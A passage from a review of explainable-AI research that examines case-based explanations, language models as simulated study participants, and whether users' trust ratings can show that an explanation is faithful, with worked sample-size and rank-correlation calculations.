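The 0.425 correlation also needs some caution, because Warren and colleagues report negative correlations between trust and agreement in all three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had almost the same average trust and similar average agreement, so combining them could hardly turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. A sign error somewhere in the reported figures seems the most likely explanation.

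### Language models as participants

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The five human studies of case explanations that Gates and Leake found in 2021 covered four subjects, and the data for only one of these were public. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) propose using language models as stand-in participants for early tests. They adapted five published experiments for 14 models. The original materials for three of these experiments were no longer available.

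One of the five was Chen and colleagues' income task, which Kenny and colleagues rebuilt from census data. They told each model to act as a study participant, gave it five solved examples and asked it to judge a new person's income. Each model judged every person three times: without advice, with advice and feature weights, and with advice and two nearest neighbours, shown with the same details as in 2023. Each model made 416 judgements per condition.

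The 2023 participants had been most accurate with neighbours (71.1%), followed by no advice (61.1%) and feature weights (60.6%). Kenny and colleagues measured how well each model reproduced this order with a rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With three conditions and no ties, Spearman's ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Four models reproduced the human order of the conditions exactly (ρ = 1). One scored 0.87, which implies a tie, and the other nine scored 0.5.

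All 14 scores were positive, but a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret. It means that a model swapped two adjacent conditions, and the importance of the error depends on which two. Swapping the no-advice and feature-weights conditions hardly matters, because the human difference between them was only half a point, but a model that swapped the neighbours and no-advice conditions missed the main finding. A random order would score 0.5 or better half the time. When Kenny and colleagues resampled the models' answers to test how stable the scores were, only eight of the 14 had intervals entirely above zero.

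The method failed more clearly on other tasks. On Chen and colleagues' biography task, the models were so accurate without help that advice could do little to improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main analysis. Two Claude models that reproduced the income ranking perfectly scored −0.5 on a task about improving a diabetes classifier, so success on one experiment doesn't show that a model can stand in for people on another.

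Across 26 pairs of conditions, the models tended to agree with people more often when the difference between conditions was larger in the human data (ρ = 0.54). The models are therefore least dependable for small differences, which also require the most human participants to detect.

Even a perfect ranking is much weaker than a match with human behaviour. Imagine a model that scores 91% with neighbours, 90% without advice and 89% with feature weights. Its ρ is 1, but it has turned a ten-point benefit into one point. Kenny and colleagues show that the order of two conditions is sure to survive if the model's errors in estimating the two human averages differ by less than the human gap:

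|error₁ − error₂| < |human average₁ − human average₂|

The order of nearest-neighbour explanations and no advice is guaranteed even if their errors differ by almost 10 points, but the order of no advice and feature weights is guaranteed only if their errors differ by less than half a point.

The condition only concerns averages. A model and a person can both be right 71% of the time while accepting different pieces of wrong advice, so matching accuracy doesn't show that they over-rely in the same way. Repeated answers from one model also don't reproduce the variety of a human sample. The models had no money at stake, and on the income task they did not get tired or build up trust from one customer to the next.

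Like the 2023 original, the experiment had no advice-only condition, a limit that Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend the method as a supplement to human studies. It seems a sensible way to rule out confusing displays before paying several hundred participants to test them.

### A design that separates the case from its differences

A researcher could randomly assign people to three groups to find out whether users benefit from the past case itself or from seeing how it differs from the current one. All three groups would judge the same customers and receive the same advice.

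| Group | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Advice | The advice alone |
| Case | The advice and a past case |
| Differences | The advice, the same past case and a difference display |

The gap between the advice group and the case group measures the effect of showing the case, while the gap between the case group and the differences group measures the added effect of pointing out the case's differences.

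Each person would judge 24 customers, with right advice on 16 and wrong advice on eight. For both right and wrong advice, half the past cases would be sound, meaning that they closely match the customer on alcohol, food and length of stay. The other half would be unsound. These would be real visitors with the advised outcome, labelled as similar on the screen, who match the customer only on gender and frame size. Raees and Papangelis describe a precedent for varying advice and explanations in this way. Morrison and colleagues (2024) extended the measures of reliance to cover incorrect explanations of right advice and correct explanations of wrong advice. The table shows the four combinations when the advice is "over".

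| | Sound case | Unsound case |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice: the customer is over | A man who drank the same amount failed his test (8 customers) | A man who drank twice as much failed his test (8 customers) |
| Wrong advice: the customer is under | A man who drank the same amount failed his test (4 customers) | A man who drank twice as much failed his test (4 customers) |

For half the customers, the system would advise "under" and the examples would be reversed. The difference display would always be accurate, so it would show that a case was unsound by listing the extra alcohol. The researcher would have to explain the deception afterwards.

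If past cases simply persuade people, the case group will accept more advice than the advice group, regardless of whether the advice is right or the case is sound. If the difference display helps people judge relevance, the differences group will reject more wrong advice than the case group when the case is unsound. It may also reject more right advice then, because people who notice a bad precedent may distrust the advice. The display will probably help least when wrong advice comes with a sound case, since nothing on the screen then reveals the error.

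Participants would answer once before seeing the advice and once after, as in most of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so that the researcher could calculate both reliance rates. Committing to an answer may make people cling to it, so reliance could be lower than in a real pub. Each person would see the customers in a different random order, earn money for right final answers and get no feedback until the end. They would rate convincingness after each final answer and fill in a trust questionnaire of several questions once, at the end. They would then judge six more customers without advice, so that the researcher could see whether their own judgement had changed.

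Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 30% for one kind of case requires about 142 people per group, or 426 across three groups. This figure comes from the earlier formula (353 × 1.6 ÷ 4), with four wrong recommendations for each kind of case and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person. Because a third of the advice is wrong, the researcher should repeat the most important comparison with 10% wrong advice and a larger sample.

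Every past case in this design supports the advice, so the experiment cannot test the effect of neighbours that contradict it. A fourth group could see the true nearest neighbour whatever its outcome, which would require another 142 people.

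## Can trust ratings show that an explanation is correct?

Trust ratings can't show that an explanation is correct, because users rate what they see, and the screen may look the same whether or not the system used the past case it displays. Ratings can show whether people notice visible faults, but someone has to test the records and the system directly to find hidden ones.

### Three kinds of correctness

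An explanation that shows a past case can be correct in three ways. The advice may be right. The case may be as presented: a real customer, accurately recorded, who is the nearest neighbour under the stated similarity measure. The case may also accurately reflect how the system produced the advice.

The table shows how users' trust in an explanation can fail to match its correctness. The system advises "over" in every row. Aidan, Brendan and Colm are the three past customers from the earlier example.

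| In the pub | Advice right? | Case as claimed? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network predicts "over", a second program finds Aidan, and the customer fails his test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A typing error turns Brendan into an 80-kilogram man who ate a snack, which makes him the nearest neighbour. The system copies his outcome, and the customer fails | Yes | No | Yes |
| A network predicts "over", the screen shows an invented drinker, and the customer fails | Yes | No | No |
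| The system copies Aidan's outcome, but the customer has had longer to clear the alcohol and passes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A network predicts "over", a second program finds Aidan, and the customer passes | No | Yes | No |
| With triple weight on time, Colm is the nearest neighbour, but somebody recorded his pass as a fail. The system copies the fail, and the customer passes | No | No | Yes |

If a second program finds Aidan, it compares the two men's recorded details without using the network. A twin system takes its similarity measure from the network, so there would be more reason to call its explanation faithful. But "faithful" could mean either that Aidan resembles the customer in the respects that mattered to the network, or that Aidan's record strongly affected what the network learned. These need different tests, because one can be true without the other.

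How much faithfulness matters depends on what the landlord wants to know. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, a reply to Dodge's argument against such explanations, separates trust in an answer from trust in a system. Leake argues that any similar case can support trust in an answer if similar problems have similar outcomes and the records are good. Aidan's failed test is evidence about tonight's customer no matter how the system reached its advice. Cases can support trust in the system only if the program chooses them by the factors the system itself uses.

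This is a position paper with no experiment, but the distinction reveals a problem with trust questionnaires. They often ask users to judge the system's future advice, where faithfulness matters most and users have the least evidence.

### The argument from identical screens

The case against using ratings as proof of faithfulness can be set out in five steps.

1. Users rate what they see.
2. Two systems can give the same advice and show the same past case, although only one of them used that case.
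3. Users will therefore give both systems the same ratings, apart from chance differences.
4. Only one of the two explanations is faithful.
5. So the ratings alone can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

Step 1 needs a qualification, because users also bring their own knowledge and whatever they have heard about the system. Randomly assigning people to the two systems should balance these influences. Ratings might also differ if a designer told users which system copied the case. But users would then be rating the designer's statement, and a dishonest designer could say the same about the other system.

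Step 2 is easy to defend for a single customer. It is less obvious that two different systems could agree all year, but *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that an explanation can match every prediction of a model while using a different feature. The proof relies on two features that always have the same value. Suppose that each pub customer's bill rises exactly in line with the alcohol he drinks. A model that uses only the bill and an explanation that uses only alcohol will then agree about every customer. They can disagree when a customer buys a round for his friends, because his bill then includes alcohol he didn't drink.

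That exception suggests a reply to the argument, which is that users may notice inconsistencies over many cases. If the nearest neighbour passed his test and the system still advises "over", the landlord knows that the system did not simply copy the neighbour's outcome. Suppose a network disagrees with the nearest neighbour for 5% of customers. The chance of seeing at least one disagreement among n customers is:

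1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 46% for 12 customers, the number in Gates and colleagues' 2023 study, 64% for 20 and more than 99% for 100.

The reply fails if the designer restricts the search to past cases with the advised outcome, as Doyle and colleagues' method does, because the landlord will then never see a contradiction. The displayed case will sometimes not be the true nearest neighbour, but he can discover that only by searching the file himself. Even with an unrestricted search, a hundred screens without a contradiction would not show that the system copied the displayed cases, although a contradiction can show that it did not copy a particular case.

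People may also be poor at working out how a system decides, even with practice. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI system that sorted curves into two classes. A peak or valley in each curve determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that supposedly decided the class. The band covered the right part completely for one group, and overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others.

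Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the system's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

| Overlap between the band and the deciding part | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People performed clearly worse when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, many people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some who predicted the answers well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the system used.

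Participants also rated the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the system. These ratings correlated with actual performance only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. Baer and colleagues treat this as an exploratory result, and it concerns highlighted curves rather than past cases. If it holds more widely, researchers can use ratings to judge understanding only when they already know that the explanations are correct, so ratings would not help them find out whether an explanation is correct.

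The argument shows that ratings alone can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, but they may still carry some information about it. When the screens differ, faithful explanations may look different from unfaithful ones, and people may prefer them. Suppose 60% of faithful explanations get a rating of 4 or more, compared with 50% of unfaithful ones, and half of all explanations are faithful. A high rating then raises the chance that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. But nobody could know these two rates without first measuring faithfulness in some other way.

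### When ratings follow appearances

Researchers have deliberately varied the quality of explanations in several experiments. The three with the most detailed results on trust date from 2019 or 2020. Their explanations were highlighted words, rules or short messages, so the results apply only by analogy to explanations that show past cases.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged them again with a system's labels. The system was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the condition. Some participants saw the four words that had most influenced the label highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted in the same way, and some saw no highlighting. The study had 286 valid participants, about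 32 in each of its nine conditions.

A 19-item questionnaire measured trust. The last column shows how often people switched to the system's answer when their own was right and the system's was wrong.

| System's accuracy | Highlighted words | Average trust | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
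| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

For the most accurate system, people gave the faithful and the random highlights the same trust score. For the system with 76% accuracy, they trusted the random highlights significantly less. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that this system violated people's expectations twice, through its errors and its nonsensical explanations. The questionnaire therefore distinguished the random highlights in only one of these two systems, and a researcher who did not already know which words were random could not have told which result to believe.

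The results for the 97% system also give some reason to doubt that faithful explanations protect users. People who saw the influential words reported less trust than those who saw none, yet they followed wrong labels more often. The second finding is shaky because a system that is right 97% of the time gave each person only about one wrong label to follow. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and highly variable.

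Lakkaraju and Bastani built explanations meant to deceive. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, along with three sets of simple rules that imitated its predictions. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

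| What the student saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four facts | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between one in ten and seven in ten would rarely arise by chance. It was sensible for the students to look for race and gender in the rules and to trust the model when they found neither. Although their ratings fit the rules they were shown, they were wrong about the model.

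Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that letting people ask questions about the model may help. Six other students could explore it through several sets of rules, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model, but six people are too few to show that this approach works.

An accurate record of a past case could mislead in the same way if the display left out a feature the model uses. If a lending model relies on race, and the screen shows a past borrower's income, debts and repayments but not their race, the loan officer will see a reasonable precedent.

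An explanation may not even need content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, borrowed this idea from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When someone with only a few pages asked to go first, 60% of people agreed. This rose to 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the only reason given was "because I have to make copies".

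Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, using a mock-up of a nutrition app that recommended a salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as a message that the app needed their details because the algorithm needed them. The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's level of certainty.

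| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Strongly agreed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Two more people felt they understood the algorithm after an empty explanation than after a real one, but the real explanations produced stronger agreement with statements about trust. All the participants had a background in information technology, and the researchers reported no significance tests because the groups were small.

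The effect does not always occur. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of predictions about whether a song had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition.

Still, Eiband and colleagues usefully suggest that studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. When the explanation is a past case, an irrelevant case can serve as the empty version. The unrelated digits in Ford and colleagues' 2020 experiments came close to this, and similar digits did not raise trust any higher than unrelated ones.

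### When the examples don't match the advice

The experiment most relevant to past cases is the bird study that Casolin and colleagues cited. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023; final version 2024), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues asked 136 people to identify birds, first on their own and then with an AI system's suggestion. About half saw written explanations. The other 67 saw the three most similar pictures from the system's training data, without the species names.

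Each person judged 12 birds, three for each combination of advice (right or wrong) and explanation ("correct" or "incorrect"). An explanation made of three pictures counted as correct if all of them showed the suggested species, and as incorrect if at least two showed something else.

The table gives the two reliance rates for people who saw pictures.

| | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) |
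|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, matching pictures | 91% | 4% |
| Non-experts, mismatched pictures | 65% | 6% |
| Experts, matching pictures | 56% | 29% |
| Experts, mismatched pictures | 40% | 57% |

When the advice was right, people followed it less often if the pictures didn't match it. The drop was significant for non-experts (p = 0.01) but not for experts (p = 0.10). When the advice was wrong, experts kept their right answers about twice as often if the pictures didn't match the advice (p < 0.01), while non-experts almost always changed theirs to follow the advice. Written explanations showed no significant differences of this kind.

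This pattern fits Casolin and colleagues' suggestion that people judged the advice by whether the pictures matched it. One participant wanted the system to use confident wording only "when all of the reference pictures match up". This rule is reasonable, but the pictures can all match the advice even when the advice is wrong.

An explanation that the study labelled "incorrect" was not necessarily unfaithful. The program found every set of pictures the same way, by comparing features that the system had extracted. In one case the system correctly suggested a Nashville warbler, but the three nearest pictures showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. These may well have been the most similar pictures by the network's features. If so, the explanation was faithful, but the mismatch in species could have led people to reject good advice.

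An explanation classed as incorrect could still show the correct species. In one case, the system mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three neighbours were Tennessee warblers. They counted as incorrect because they didn't match the system's suggestion, but an expert who recognised them could use them to identify the bird. Such cases may explain some of the experts' success with mismatched pictures.

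Morrison and colleagues measured decisions rather than trust ratings, so their experiment shows that people react to a visible mismatch but not that their trust ratings would reflect it. In 2026, Baer and colleagues listed three experiments that had deliberately made explanations incorrect and measured how well people performed. One was Morrison and colleagues' experiment, and the other two used only text. Baer and colleagues' own experiment was the first to vary correctness by degrees, but it used highlighted curves rather than past cases. No experiment has yet varied the faithfulness of past cases by degrees while keeping their resemblance to the current case the same.

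### Testing the explanation itself

The simplest check is to compare what the screen shows with the records. An auditor can look up the breath test result, confirm that Aidan stayed for 90 minutes, and recalculate how similar he and everyone else in the file are to tonight's customer. With 127 drinkers, a computer can do this almost instantly. The check would catch the typing error that changed Brendan's weight, the invented drinker, and a search restricted to cases that agree with the system's answer.

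This check would not catch a breathalyser that misread a sober man, because the record would match the printout. It would also miss a badly chosen similarity measure, since Aidan can be the nearest case under weights that make no sense. It does not test faithfulness either, so the second program in the first row of the opening table would pass perfectly.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa et al., 2020) proposes tests of the similarity measure itself. One test takes pictures from ten categories, such as cats, frogs and aeroplanes, and trains a network to label them only as animals or vehicles. When the network correctly labels a cat as an animal, the most similar training picture should be another cat. A frog would be a poor explanation, because it would imply that the cat is an animal because a frog is one.

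In the pub, the "over" group might include big men who drank all evening and slight women who had two large glasses of wine. A measure that selected a slight woman's failed test to explain the prediction for a big man would not meet this standard.

The test needs no human raters, and a measure that often fails it will produce poor precedents. But a measure can pass by finding sensible matches that may not reflect how the model works. A network trained only to separate animals from vehicles might respond to cats and frogs in much the same way. A frog could then show more accurately than another cat what the network treats as similar to a cat, but the measure that selected the frog would fail. The test also applies only to correct predictions, so it leaves out explanations of wrong advice, which are the most likely to do harm.

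A related check is to scramble the numbers the network has learned and search again. If Aidan still comes up as the nearest neighbour for every customer he matched before, the search does not depend on anything the network learned. If the results change, the search depends on the network, but not necessarily in the way the designer claims.

One can test whether a past case affected the advice by removing it and checking whether the advice changes. In the simple pub system with equal weights, deleting Aidan's record makes Colm the nearest neighbour, by 0.75 to Brendan's 0.74, and the advice changes from "over" to "under". Deleting Brendan's record instead leaves the advice unchanged. These results are strong evidence that the advice came from Aidan's record.

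The method can fail if several cases would have led to the same answer. Suppose the file contains another man with the same details and outcome as Aidan. Deleting Aidan's record would then leave the advice unchanged, even though the system had copied that record.

With a neural network, the researcher has to delete the case and train the network again. Training usually involves some randomness, so two networks trained on identical data can give slightly different predictions. Suppose retraining alone moves the predicted chance of "over" by about one percentage point (its standard deviation), and that removing Aidan lowers it by 0.4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of networks needed on each side is:

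7.84 × 2 × 1² ÷ 0.4² = 98

Checking one precedent for one customer would require training 98 networks with Aidan's record and 98 without it. Influence functions, described earlier, estimate the record's effect without retraining, but someone still has to check the estimate.

Retraining also tests only whether Aidan's record affected what the network learned. The designer of a twin system might instead claim that the network weighs the two men's features in the same way, which could be true even if the network had never seen Aidan's record.

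Another approach is to compare the explanation's estimate with the model's output for many customers. The estimate is the past case's outcome for a nearest neighbour, or the adjusted figure for an adjusted case, as in the faithfulness measure for *Comparables XAI*. If the estimate and the output rarely agree, the explanation is a poor guide to the model.

An agreement score needs to be compared with a baseline, however. Papenmeier and colleagues checked their highlights by giving each system only the four highlighted words and comparing its label with the one it had given the whole tweet. The labels matched 97% to 100% of the time when the highlighted words were the influential ones, and 72% to 77% of the time when they were random. A score of 75% could therefore come from an explanation that carries no information about which words mattered.

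An explanation can match a model's decisions almost perfectly and still misrepresent how the model makes them. The rules that led 88% of law students to trust the bail model agreed with it 98.2% of the time but left out race and gender, which the model used. The rules could still agree with the model this often because other facts about a defendant partly reveal both.

A better comparison changes one feature at a time. The researcher can give the pub model a customer with the same drinks but a larger bill. If the model's prediction changes and the explanation's estimate does not, the explanation leaves out something the model uses. Baer and colleagues point out that the results depend on how the researcher alters the features, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results. An altered customer may also be impossible, such as a man who ordered nothing and owes €80, and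 the model's prediction for him may reveal little about its predictions for real customers.

A researcher can check these tests on systems whose workings are known. One could build a pub system that copies the nearest neighbour and another that uses a network, and show the same cases in both. A test of whether the displayed case produced the advice should distinguish the two systems, but trust ratings will not, because users see identical screens.

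### What ratings are good for

Trust ratings are evidence of whether people will use a system. A landlord who finds the precedents absurd will switch the program off, even if those precedents accurately reflect how it reached its answer. The Madrid oncologists' confusion in 2023 was worth knowing about before anyone installed the tool in a clinic, and calculating the distances between cases would not have revealed it.

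Trust ratings can also show whether people notice faulty explanations, provided that the researcher knows which explanations are faulty and assigns them at random. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. They had noticed the weak explanations, but their estimates were wrong because a classifier can be accurate for reasons that look odd to people.

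An average rating means little without a comparison of this kind. In Gates and colleagues' 2023 study, every display's average rating was above the midpoint, even though about half the predictions were wrong.

For past cases, a researcher could give one group of landlords sound precedents and another group precedents with a visible fault, such as a man described as similar who drank twice as much. A third group could see precedents with a fault that the screen does not reveal, such as a wrongly entered breath test. The trust scores of individuals in Papenmeier and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 0.5. With the same spread, detecting a gap of 0.4 points, like the one between influential and random words at 76% accuracy, takes about 25 people per group:

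7.84 × 2 × 0.5² ÷ 0.4² = 24.5

Detecting a gap of 0.1 would take 392.

If landlords rate the visibly faulty precedents lower than the sound ones, they have noticed something wrong. If they rate both kinds the same, they may have missed the fault or thought it unimportant, and a follow-up question would help show which. They will probably rate the precedents with wrongly entered breath tests as highly as the sound ones, because nothing on the screen differs. Somebody would have to check the records to find those errors.
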